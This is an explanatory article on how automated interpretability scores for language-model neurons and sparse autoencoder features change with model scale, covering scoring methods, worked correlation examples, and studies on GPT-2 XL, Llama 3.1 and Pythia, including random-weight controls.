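# How automated interpretability scores of neurons and features change with model scale

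## What the scores measure and what can grow

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what activates a small part of another. The description is then scored on how well it predicts when that part is active. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed the method, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older and much smaller GPT-2. Other researchers quickly adopted it because nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand.

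The OpenAI team also found that scores fall as the model being described grows. This has several possible explanations, some of which have little to do with what large models represent. Telling them apart requires knowing how the score is computed and which quantity has grown.

### Neurons, superposition and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of the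 feed-forward part. A neuron has one value for each token, called its activation, and the paper counts the neuron as having fired when that value is above zero. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 8 on the word "stop" and 0 on every word around it. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

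Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A short description of a polysemantic neuron must either leave out most of what it responds to or be vague.

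The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, so it can hold more than *n* concepts only if their directions overlap. In an invented layer with two neurons and three concepts, citations might raise neuron 1, Korean text neuron 2, and dialogue both equally. Each concept has its own direction, but neuron 1 is active for both citations and dialogue. Overlapping concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that superposition is therefore useful only if each concept is rarely active.

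If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, the directions would make better units of study than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network for finding them. It takes the list of activations *x* at one token and computes from it a list *c*, usually a longer one, whose entries are zero or positive. It then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one direction for each entry of *c*. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

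‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

The squared distance between *x* and the rebuilt list *x̂* penalises an inaccurate copy. The sum of the entries of *c*, multiplied by a constant α, penalises a copy that needs many features at once. Each entry of *c* belongs to one dictionary feature, and the number of features is the dictionary size. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

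Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates only on apostrophes, but not on those in "we'll" or "don't", which other features cover. But the network is trained only to reproduce activations using few features at a time, so its features may not match anything a person would recognise. A dictionary feature therefore needs a description and a score, just as a neuron does.

### From strongly activating texts to a score

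Scoring involves three language models: the subject model, which contains the neuron or feature under study; the explainer, which writes the description; and the scorer, which uses the description to make predictions. Researchers call the scorer a simulator when it predicts a value for every token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class, that the models' sizes are typically uneven: OpenAI's subject model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-4, which is vastly larger, served as both explainer and simulator.

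Researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record the unit's activation on every token. The OpenAI team used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to Lee and colleagues, and took them from the kind of text the subject model was trained on. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation written beside each token. Cunningham and colleagues use nearly the same method and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Feldhus and Kopf object that this rescaling loses some precision.

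The explainer writes a phrase describing the unit, such as GPT-4's "legal terms and court case references" for one dictionary feature. The scorer then receives this phrase and new texts, without their activations, and predicts where or how strongly the unit is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations. The texts must be new because a description can fit five excerpts by chance.

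A feature's explanation depends a good deal on which excerpts the explainer sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) show the explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens each and compare several ways of choosing them. For one feature, the strongest examples led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a looser description that covered zones, cushions, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy. Using only the strongest examples tends to produce a tidier description, but researchers can tell whether it holds for weaker activations only if the scoring texts include them.

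### Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores

The original OpenAI work used the simulation score. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which runs from −1 to 1. Predictions that match the real pattern perfectly give 1, and predictions unrelated to it give 0, the chance level. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so predictions that are all exactly half the real values still give 1. Simulation takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues count about 105,000 input tokens for 100 texts, even in its more efficient form, against about 17,000 for the detection score, one of several alternatives they introduced.

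For a detection score, the scorer reads whole texts and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. In an example from the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use, the description concerns positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The scorer should accept a fragment about a Patriots tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. When half the texts are activating, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

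A fuzzing score instead tests the description on specific tokens. The scorer sees a text with certain tokens in brackets and judges whether the description fits all of them. Under the football description, the scorer should accept brackets around "tight end" and reject brackets around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches. Chance is again 0.5. Paulo and colleagues checked these baselines by scoring random descriptions and got a median of 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing.

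Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Paulo and colleagues report accuracy, the share of correct decisions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under a curve, or AUC. For detection, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counted as half. Chance level is 0.5 for both measures when the two classes are equally large, but the measures can otherwise differ.

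The scores can also disagree about the same description because they test different things. Detection does not require the scorer to locate the active token. Fuzzing marks a candidate token, which the scorer only has to accept or reject. Simulation requires the scorer to predict a value for every token, with no hints. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature description about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to distinguish marked links from marked text that contained no link, which is easy. For simulation, it had to work out which parts of the address activate the feature, and the description did not help with that.

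A detection score of 0.6 is closer to chance than a correlation of 0.6. Suppose a researcher tests detection on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. A score of 0.6 means that the scorer classified 120 of the 200 texts correctly, when guessing would get about 100 right. That is one fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score, while a correlation of 0.6 is three fifths of the way from its chance level of 0 to 1. Doubling the detection score and subtracting 1 puts chance at 0 and turns 0.6 into 0.2. The two scores still measure different things, because the rescaled score counts correct decisions about whole texts, while the correlation depends on the size of activations at single tokens.

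### A simulation score worked by hand

The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues had earlier credited Leo Gao, of the OpenAI team, with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad. Suppose that the explainer writes "the word *stop*" and omits the condition about the preceding word. The scorer applies this description to the sentence "Don't stop now, the bus stop is near." All activations in the table are invented, and "Don't" counts as one token for simplicity.

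| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation | Real minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| stop | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| now | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| , | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | −1 | 8 | −8 |
| is | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| near | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
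| . | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The real activations add up to 10 and have a mean of 1. The predicted ones add up to 20 and have a mean of 2. Multiplying the two deviations for each token and adding the products gives 60. The squared deviations add up to 58 for the real activations and to 160 for the predicted ones. The correlation is the sum of products divided by the square root of 58 × 160:

60 / √(58 × 160) = 60 / 96.3 ≈ 0.62

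A better description, "the word *stop* after *don't*", would lead the scorer to predict 10 for the first "stop" and 0 everywhere else. The same calculation gives 70 / √(58 × 90), or about 0.97. The score is below 1 because neither description covers the small activation on "now".

If the sentence had "bus lane" in place of "bus stop" and the real activations were the same, the broad description would produce exactly the same predictions as the precise one and would also score 0.97. It would still be too broad, but the sentence would no longer contain a word that shows this. EleutherAI makes this point in terms of recall, the share of activating text that a description covers, and precision, the share of the text it covers that is activating. Simulation scoring, as researchers usually do it, favours recall because most of the scoring texts contain few near misses like "bus stop".

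### Strongly activating texts and random texts

The texts used for scoring can be those that activate the unit most strongly, random samples from the corpus, or both. Scoring on an even mixture is called top-and-random scoring. Cunningham and colleagues use five fragments with high activations and five random fragments in which the activation is not constant. Each fragment has 64 tokens, so a unit's score is based on 640 tokens.

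Random texts reflect how a unit behaves in general, and Cunningham and colleagues consider them preferable when the sample is large enough. But most units are rarely active, so a small random sample can miss their strong activations. If a unit is strongly active on one token in 10,000 (an invented but plausible rate), a random sample of 640 tokens has only about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one strong activation. Without one, the correlation would depend on small fluctuations that the description was never meant to capture, and a perfectly good description could score near zero.

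Adding the strongest texts removes that problem but creates another. The high activations dominate the correlation, and they come from the same part of the activation range as the excerpts the explainer used to write its description. This raises the score of a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron is very active on Korean text and moderately active on citations, for example, the explainer may see Korean text in all five top excerpts and write "Korean text". The strongest scoring texts are also Korean, so the top-and-random score can be fairly high, whereas a large enough sample of random texts would include the citations that the description misses. Atkinson and Feucht consider this leniency useful because it lets researchers test whether the method would work on units without mixed meanings, even if no simple description of the whole neuron exists.

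Detection and fuzzing scores also depend on the choice of texts, especially the non-activating ones. Random non-activating texts seldom contain the word "stop", so the scorer could apply the over-broad description to them and make almost no mistakes. Paulo and colleagues suggest harder counterexamples, taken from texts that activate a similar feature. Detection scores from random counterexamples and from deliberately similar ones should not appear on the same graph.

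### Subject model, explainer, scorer and dictionary

A claim that scores change with scale needs to specify what has grown. Here, model scale means the number of parameters in the subject model. A larger subject model generally has more and wider layers, so it has more neurons to describe, and its neurons may also respond to subtler things. To isolate the effect of subject model size, an experimenter uses the same explainer and scorer throughout.

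The explainer can grow while the subject model stays fixed, which changes the descriptions but not the units. The scorer can also grow, which changes only the predictions it makes from the descriptions. A weak scorer may misread a good description. Conversely, Feldhus and Kopf worry that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at finding patterns as much as the quality of the description.

In practice, researchers often change the scorer because of limited access. The form of simulation that takes less compute needs the scorer's token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not supply for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to write descriptions and GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations, and Lee and colleagues also used a version of GPT-3.5. Both groups thus used a slightly different scorer from OpenAI's, whatever the subject model.

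A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can grow independently of everything else. Paulo and colleagues, for example, use dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 131,000 features for the same subject model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A larger dictionary can divide a concept more finely, with several narrow apostrophe features replacing one general apostrophe feature. This complicates comparisons across model scale, because a researcher can defensibly fix either the dictionary size or the number of features per dimension, but the other then changes along with the subject model. Cunningham and colleagues study two Pythia models whose activation lists have 512 and 1,024 entries. If both models get a dictionary of 2,048 features, the smaller has four features per dimension and the larger has two. If both get two features per dimension, the smaller has 1,024 features and the larger has 2,048.

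### Proposed causes of falling scores

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of the original work, gives two reasons why a short description may fail. A neuron could represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. OpenAI also sees room to improve the explainer. A problem that is equally severe in every model would lower all scores alike, so any of these can explain a fall in scores only if it gets worse as the subject model grows.

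A large model might learn a concept with no human counterpart, such as a regularity in text that people have never noticed. A unit could track it consistently even though no short phrase in any language conveys it. If such units become more common with scale, scores in large models should stay low even after researchers separate mixed concepts and use the best available explainers, including humans. A method that needs no words, such as a small classifier with access to the text, should still predict the activations well. That combination would help distinguish this cause of low scores from others, but it is not quite conclusive, because a familiar concept that takes a whole page to state would produce much the same results.

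A description of a polysemantic neuron could fail even if each of the neuron's meanings is ordinary, such as citations or Korean text, because it has to cover all of them. It is less obvious why this should get worse with scale, because a larger model also has more neurons to spread its concepts across. The number of concepts would have to grow faster than the number of dimensions, or the model would have to mix concepts differently. If mixing is responsible, the fall in scores should disappear when researchers replace the neurons with less mixed units from the same subject models and keep the explainer, scorer and texts unchanged.

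A third possible cause of lower scores in larger models is a weak explainer. Larger models may respond to patterns that people can name but that a given explainer fails to spot in a handful of excerpts. If so, a stronger explainer should raise scores more for large subject models than for small ones. An equal rise at every size would not support this account, because scores would still fall with size at the same rate.

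The scores may also fall because of a measurement artefact, even though the units have become no harder to describe. If units in larger models are active on fewer tokens, for example, a fixed sample of random texts would contain fewer strong activations, and the average score would drop even if every description were as good as before. Van der Ben and colleagues list the settings that an experimenter can vary without changing the subject model: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. If the trend is an artefact, it should shrink, vanish or reverse when researchers change the texts or the scoring method but keep the units and the quality of the descriptions the same. Researchers can also run a randomised control, which repeats the analysis on a model with random instead of trained weights. A trend that also appears there cannot come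 from anything the model has learned.

These accounts can be true together, and a single neuron may well mix three familiar concepts with a fourth that has no name. Researchers can hardly test the claim about nameless concepts on a neuron whose meanings they have not yet separated, or with an explainer that misses patterns people can name, so testing it has to wait for progress on the other causes.

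## Neuron scores in models of increasing size

The claim that larger models are harder to describe comes from a study OpenAI published on 9 May 2023, in which GPT-4 described and scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions (about a third of one per cent) scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly.

A score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Atkinson and Feucht repeat a later audit's objection that predicting activations is not enough to validate a description. OpenAI found that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones. If descriptions succeed mainly on simple neurons, the average score could fall in a larger model merely because a smaller share of its neurons is simple.

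OpenAI wrote that the technique "works poorly for larger models". Atkinson and Feucht, who summarise the full paper, write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows and improve only slowly with a larger explainer. The Decoder also reported the finding in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*. Neither summary gives the size of the fall or the range of models it covers.

The steepness of the decline matters because the scores were low to begin with. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's average as 0.151. Scores that low can't fall much further before they reach chance, and near chance they no longer distinguish neurons that are somewhat harder to describe from those that can't be described at all. If the curve flattened among the largest models, their neurons could therefore still be getting harder to describe.

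### Whether later layers are to blame

OpenAI suggested that the technique may do worse on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores in the study fall with depth, but the decline may not be even. They give an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, which is in the first quarter of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. If scores fell steadily, layer 10 should score well above the whole-model average of 0.151, but it scores slightly below it. Either scores drop early and then level off, or the two averages come from different choices of scoring text.

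Atkinson and Feucht report that scores from a second method, SASC, also become worse in later layers of BERT, an older language model. SASC generates a description of a unit from short phrases that strongly activate it. A language model then writes new text to fit the description, and the score is how much more strongly the unit responds to that text than to unrelated text. The units were directions found by an early form of dictionary learning, not individual neurons, so neurons that mix several concepts probably don't fully explain why scores fall with depth. But because SASC relies on short phrases, a unit that depends on longer context would score badly even if people could describe it.

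A plausible reason that late layers are harder is that the explainer has to describe a neuron in terms of the text, but a neuron in a late layer works on the outputs of all the layers before it. If every neuron combined just two quantities from the layer below, a neuron in layer 3 would depend on up to 8 quantities at the bottom of the model, and a neuron in layer 10 on up to 1,024. Someone who already understood layer 9 might be able to describe the layer 10 neuron in a phrase, but the explainer has only excerpts and activations.

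This could lower a larger model's average even if size as such had no effect. In an invented example, the score depends only on the layer number: neurons in layers 1 to 8 score 0.40 and neurons in all later layers score 0.10. A small model with 12 equally wide layers has eight easy layers and four hard ones, so its average is

(8 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.10) / 12 = 0.30

A large model with 24 layers has the same eight easy layers but 16 hard ones:

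(8 × 0.40 + 16 × 0.10) / 24 = 0.20

The average has fallen by a third, although every layer that exists in both models scores exactly what it did before.

Suppose instead that size itself makes neurons harder to describe, and that each part of the large model scores 0.10 less than the corresponding part of the small one. The large model's average is again 0.20. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by comparing layers that are the same fraction of the way through each model.

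| Relative depth | Small model | Large model, if only layer number matters | Large model, if size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Middle third | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Last third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If only the layer number matters, the two models' scores match in the first and last thirds of the layers and differ only in the middle third (layers 5 to 8 in the small model and layers 9 to 16 in the large one). If size matters, the large model scores lower throughout.

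Real scores would be less clear-cut. If they declined gradually from layer to layer, the large model would score lower at almost every relative depth whether only the layer number matters or size does, so the researcher would also have to compare layers with the same number. In the example, layer 8 of the large model still scores 0.40 in the first case but 0.30 in the second.

OpenAI's suggestion can explain a lower average score only if hard layers make up a larger share of deeper models. If they were always the last third, both models in the example would average 0.30. Even if the share does grow, the suggestion would show where the hard neurons are, but not why they are hard. Late layers might contain stranger concepts or more mixtures of ordinary ones, or GPT-4 might miss patterns there that a person could name.

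The number of good descriptions can also grow while the average score falls. Both invented models have eight layers whose neurons are easy to describe. If the large model's layers are twice as wide, it has twice as many of these neurons as the small model, despite its lower average. Both the average and the count matter for judging how much of a model people can understand.

### Width, training and design

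Depth and width change differently with size in different model families. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers of 28,672, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). It is 2.5 times as deep and twice as wide, so it has five times as many neurons. The same paper lists 40 layers of 32,768 neurons for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and 88 layers of 28,672 for its 123-billion-parameter model, which is deeper but narrower. If later layers cause the fall in scores, the fall might be steeper between the two Mistral models than between the two Llamas, relative to the increase in parameters.

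Width itself could affect scores because it affects how a model spreads concepts over its neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examined this with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a known property of the text from a model's activations. It tested for more than 100 properties in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. On average, representations became sparser as the models grew, meaning that fewer neurons carried a given property, although individual properties followed several different patterns. Scores can fall despite this sparsity, which alone would make familiar concepts easier to find in the single neurons of a larger model. A probe looks only for a property that the researcher has already chosen. If a neuron carries that property clearly but also responds to five others that nobody probed for, its description would still score badly.

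A larger model may also have been trained on more text, and it usually predicts text better even when trained on the same amount. OpenAI ran separate experiments on the subject model's size and its training time. It also reported better explanation scores for models trained with different activation functions, the formulas that convert a neuron's input into its activation, so a design choice unrelated to size can affect scores too. This is a problem for any comparison between a small model from one family and a large model from another.

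### Neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, published the best-known later attempt to describe every neuron in a model. They described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so each neuron received two descriptions, one for each sign. For example, one neuron that responds to American coasts activates positively on eastern places, such as the "east coast", and negatively on Portland and Puget Sound.

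The procedure follows the outline of OpenAI's but changes most of the components. The texts are a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations, because the subject model is a chatbot. The explainer is GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with extra training on successful descriptions. It writes 25 candidate descriptions. Another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained as a simulator, predicts the activations from each description, and the procedure keeps the description that gives the best predictions. Each set of scoring texts contains the 20 examples with the strongest activations and five random ones.

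On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the selected descriptions averaged 0.61, far above OpenAI's average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, the smaller subject model. This difference does not show that the trend has reversed, because scores also depend on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same descriptions of the same neurons with Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, using OpenAI's prompting method and no extra training, the average dropped to 0.38. That drop of 0.23 is larger than GPT-2 XL's entire average score.

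The remaining gap between 0.38 and 0.151 has no single explanation either. Choi and colleagues point out that the two projects differ in many ways, including the subject model and the source of the texts. They also tried OpenAI's format for showing activations to the explainer, which puts a number beside every token. It scored lower than marking the highly active tokens in the running text, but still above 0.151. The Llama scores do rule out a simple version of the size claim, that any model larger than GPT-2 XL must score close to zero.

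The pattern across layers is more informative because every layer belongs to the same subject model and went through the same procedure. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rises. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with two other explainers, one of them GPT-4o mini without the extra training. Neurons in this model therefore do not simply get harder to explain with depth, and OpenAI's suggestion does not apply to it unchanged. If a deeper model had the same dip at the same relative depth, its additional layers would include both easy and hard ones, and its average score would be about the same. The average would fall only if the dip covered a larger share of the layers or the scores within it were lower.

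It is unclear why GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B differ here. The models differ in design and training, and only the Llama model is a chatbot, but the studies also used different texts, explainers and simulators. Rerunning the Transluce procedure on GPT-2 XL would show whether the late rise comes from Llama or from the procedure.

The average is also a poor summary of layers 14 to 18 and layers 30 and 31, because few neurons in them score near it. The scores in each of these layers have two separate peaks, one for neurons that the descriptions fit fairly well and another for neurons that they fit badly. A lower average in a larger model could mean that all its neurons are slightly harder to describe, or that the descriptions fit a larger share of them badly. Only the full distributions of scores could distinguish these possibilities. The second would fit an increase in mixed neurons or nameless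 concepts better than a general weakness of the explainer.

### The comparison since 2023

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's size comparison using a stronger explainer. OpenAI's method is still in use. Zhang and Wang (2026) call it the standard pipeline in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, but they apply a version of it to dictionary features instead of neurons. Researchers working on neuron descriptions have mostly tried to improve them for a given model. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several language model agents together to explain polysemantic neurons, starting with a broad explanation based on strongly activating texts.

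Cost is one obstacle to scoring neurons in larger models. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) applied OpenAI's method, with GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4, to models that learn to switch off some of their own units. The researchers scored every neuron in only one of these models, citing money and time. Choi and colleagues put their cost at about $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for all of Llama 3.1 8B. At the same rate, the 70B version, with 2.3 million neurons, would cost about $106,000.

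But a sample of neurons is enough to compare model sizes. Choi and colleagues measured the dip across layers with a random sample of 2,000 neurons. At their rate, a sample that size would cost about $92 per model. A small research group could afford to score a series of five or six models, even though larger subject models cost more to run.

Pythia, EleutherAI's family of openly available models, would suit such an experiment because its larger models do not always have more layers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 32 layers for both the 2.8-billion and the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so additional layers could not explain a lower score in the larger one. The 1-billion-parameter model has only 16 layers, while the 0.4-billion one has 24. The 1-billion model should score higher than the 0.4-billion one if scores fall because large models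 have more late layers, but lower if they fall because of size itself.

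## Dictionary feature scores in models of increasing size

Researchers have recently compared scores across model sizes for dictionary features, but not for neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Scores rose with model size, but they also rose in copies of the models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. The rise is therefore weak evidence that larger models are easier to describe.

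### Scores across the Pythia models

Heap and colleagues took their features from the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. The length of this list is the model's width. The neurons in OpenAI's study are inside the feed-forward parts of the layers, so the two studies differ in both the kind of unit and its location in the model.

The sparse autoencoders in this study keep the 32 largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising large activations. Each dictionary has 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream. The researchers trained the dictionaries on 100 million tokens of web text. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1B model and every fourth layer of the 6.9B model. They then drew 100 features at random from each dictionary.

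Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the descriptions and made all the predictions, so the explainer and scorer stayed the same at every model size. The main measure was the fuzzing score, calculated as an AUC. Heap and colleagues plot the scores for each layer and state that scores rise with model size, but don't list an average for each model.

In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores tend to fall from the early layers to the late ones. The 1B model shows no such overall decline, which may account for part of the rise in scores with model size. By contrast, OpenAI had suggested that late layers lower the scores of larger models.

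Scores can also decline across layers because a dictionary was badly trained. When Heap and colleagues cut the training text for the 1B model's dictionaries to 1 million tokens, scores dropped only slightly in the earliest layers but sharply in the late ones. Too little training probably doesn't explain the decline in the small models, because training the 70M and 410M dictionaries on ten times more text produced much the same behaviour.

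### The same models with random weights

The researchers repeated the analysis on three randomised versions of each model. The first used the published Pythia weights from before training began. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

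In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was clearest in the smallest model and narrowed as the models grew, until the curves for the trained and randomised 6.9B models overlapped. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference between trained and randomised one-layer models, which fits this pattern.

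A control experiment tested whether the procedure could give a low score at all. It replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the word "stop" entered the model as a different list of numbers each time it occurred. Scores fell to nearly 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

A model with random weights still gives each token a consistent embedding, so words can be identified from the activations. One feature from the fully randomised 6.9B model responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. Another responds to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". A person could describe either feature in a few words, but Llama, the explainer, described the "Stark" feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority, which shows that it can miss even a simple pattern.

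The mathematics of superposition helps to explain why a sparse autoencoder finds such features. Suppose that *z* is a long list of concepts, only a few of which are present at any token, and that the columns of a matrix *D* hold their directions. The activations are then *x* = *Dz*. If a layer multiplies them by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so a sparse autoencoder may still recover it. Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplications. In experiments with artificial data and word embeddings, Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add some of their own.

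Neither account requires the model to have learned anything, and both could apply more strongly in a wider model. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, where 0 means perpendicular. This is 0.044 in Pythia 70M, which has 512 dimensions, and 0.016 in Pythia 6.9B, which has 4,096. Random token embeddings therefore interfere less with one another in the larger model. This could raise its scores before training begins, although Heap and colleagues did not test this.

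If the random model's score is the baseline, the part of the score that depends on training shrinks as the models grow. This doesn't necessarily mean that training adds less to large models. An AUC can't exceed 1, and fuzzing can be an easy test, so simple and sophisticated features may both score near the top. Either way, the rise in scores across the Pythia models doesn't show that people can better understand what the larger models have learned.

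### Single-word features and token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that trained and random models reach similar scores with different kinds of features. To check this, they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the texts that the explainer had seen and calculated the share *p* of the feature's total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

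*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

A feature that responds only to "Christian" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rises with depth in the trained models, so later features depend less on single words. It is generally lower in the randomised models, whose features do not become more complex in later layers. The average interpretability score largely does not reflect this difference.

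Activity scattered over unrelated tokens also produces high entropy, so high entropy alone does not make a feature abstract. The noise control, for example, has high entropy in every layer but scores near chance. Entropy and score are more informative together. In the randomised 6.9B models, features with higher entropy tend to score lower. This tendency is weaker in the trained 6.9B model, which also has features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they are active on many tokens and a single description still fits their activity.

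The published examples from the trained model include both successful and failed descriptions. A feature from layer 8 responds to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, and its description mentions economic concepts and business. A feature from layer 12 responds to fragments of computer code and an unprintable symbol, but its description lists punctuation, prepositions and determiners, which could fit almost any text.

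A better comparison of model sizes would count the features that have both high entropy and a high score. That count could rise with scale while the average score fell, or the reverse.

### Dictionary size and the number of active features

The Pythia comparison also has a problem that does not depend on random weights, because wider models received larger dictionaries. Heap and colleagues kept the number of features per dimension fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) includes the widths of three of their models, and multiplying each width by 64 gives the dictionary size.

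| Subject model | Width | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Average feature is active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 32,768 | 32 | 1 token in 1,024 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 49,152 | 32 | 1 token in 1,536 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 262,144 | 32 | 1 token in 8,192 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the dictionary grows eightfold while the number of active features stays at 32. The average feature in the largest model is therefore active an eighth as often, which leaves fewer examples to train it on. It is active on about 12,000 of the 100 million training tokens, compared with about 98,000 in the smallest model.

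Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries make the scoring task easier. Each feature in a small dictionary has to cover more of the input, while features in a large one can be more specific. Suppose a small model's dictionary has one feature for all the months and a large model's dictionary has a separate feature for "March". The explanation "the month of March" is easy to write and apply, especially when the non-activating texts are random. The large model would get the higher score even if both models represented months in the same way.

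However, their own tests do not support dictionary size as the main cause. For Pythia 160M, they varied the number of features per dimension from 16 to 128, increasing the dictionary from 12,288 to 98,304 features. The evaluation measures stayed stable across this eightfold increase, which matches the increase in dictionary size from the 70M to the 6.9B model. For Pythia 1B, they also trained dictionaries with only two features per dimension and four active features. These reproduced the activations much less accurately, but their interpretability scores were similar to those of the full-sized dictionaries.

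Features from larger dictionaries seem to be more specific in at least one model. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features for Gemma 3 27B. With the larger dictionary, texts with the same meaning in different languages shared fewer active features. Karne did not compare description scores for the two sizes, and more specific features may not score higher.

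Results are stable within a single Pythia model, so width could still explain the rise in scores across models. In the 70M model, 32 active features have to reproduce 512 numbers, or 16 per feature. In the 6.9B model, the figure is 128 per feature. Allowing 256 active features in the larger model would keep the ratio at 16, but it would add features that are weaker or less often useful, and their scores might be lower. Keeping 32 active features avoids scoring those additional features but leaves more of the larger model's activations out of the comparison.

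### Random and important features in newer comparisons

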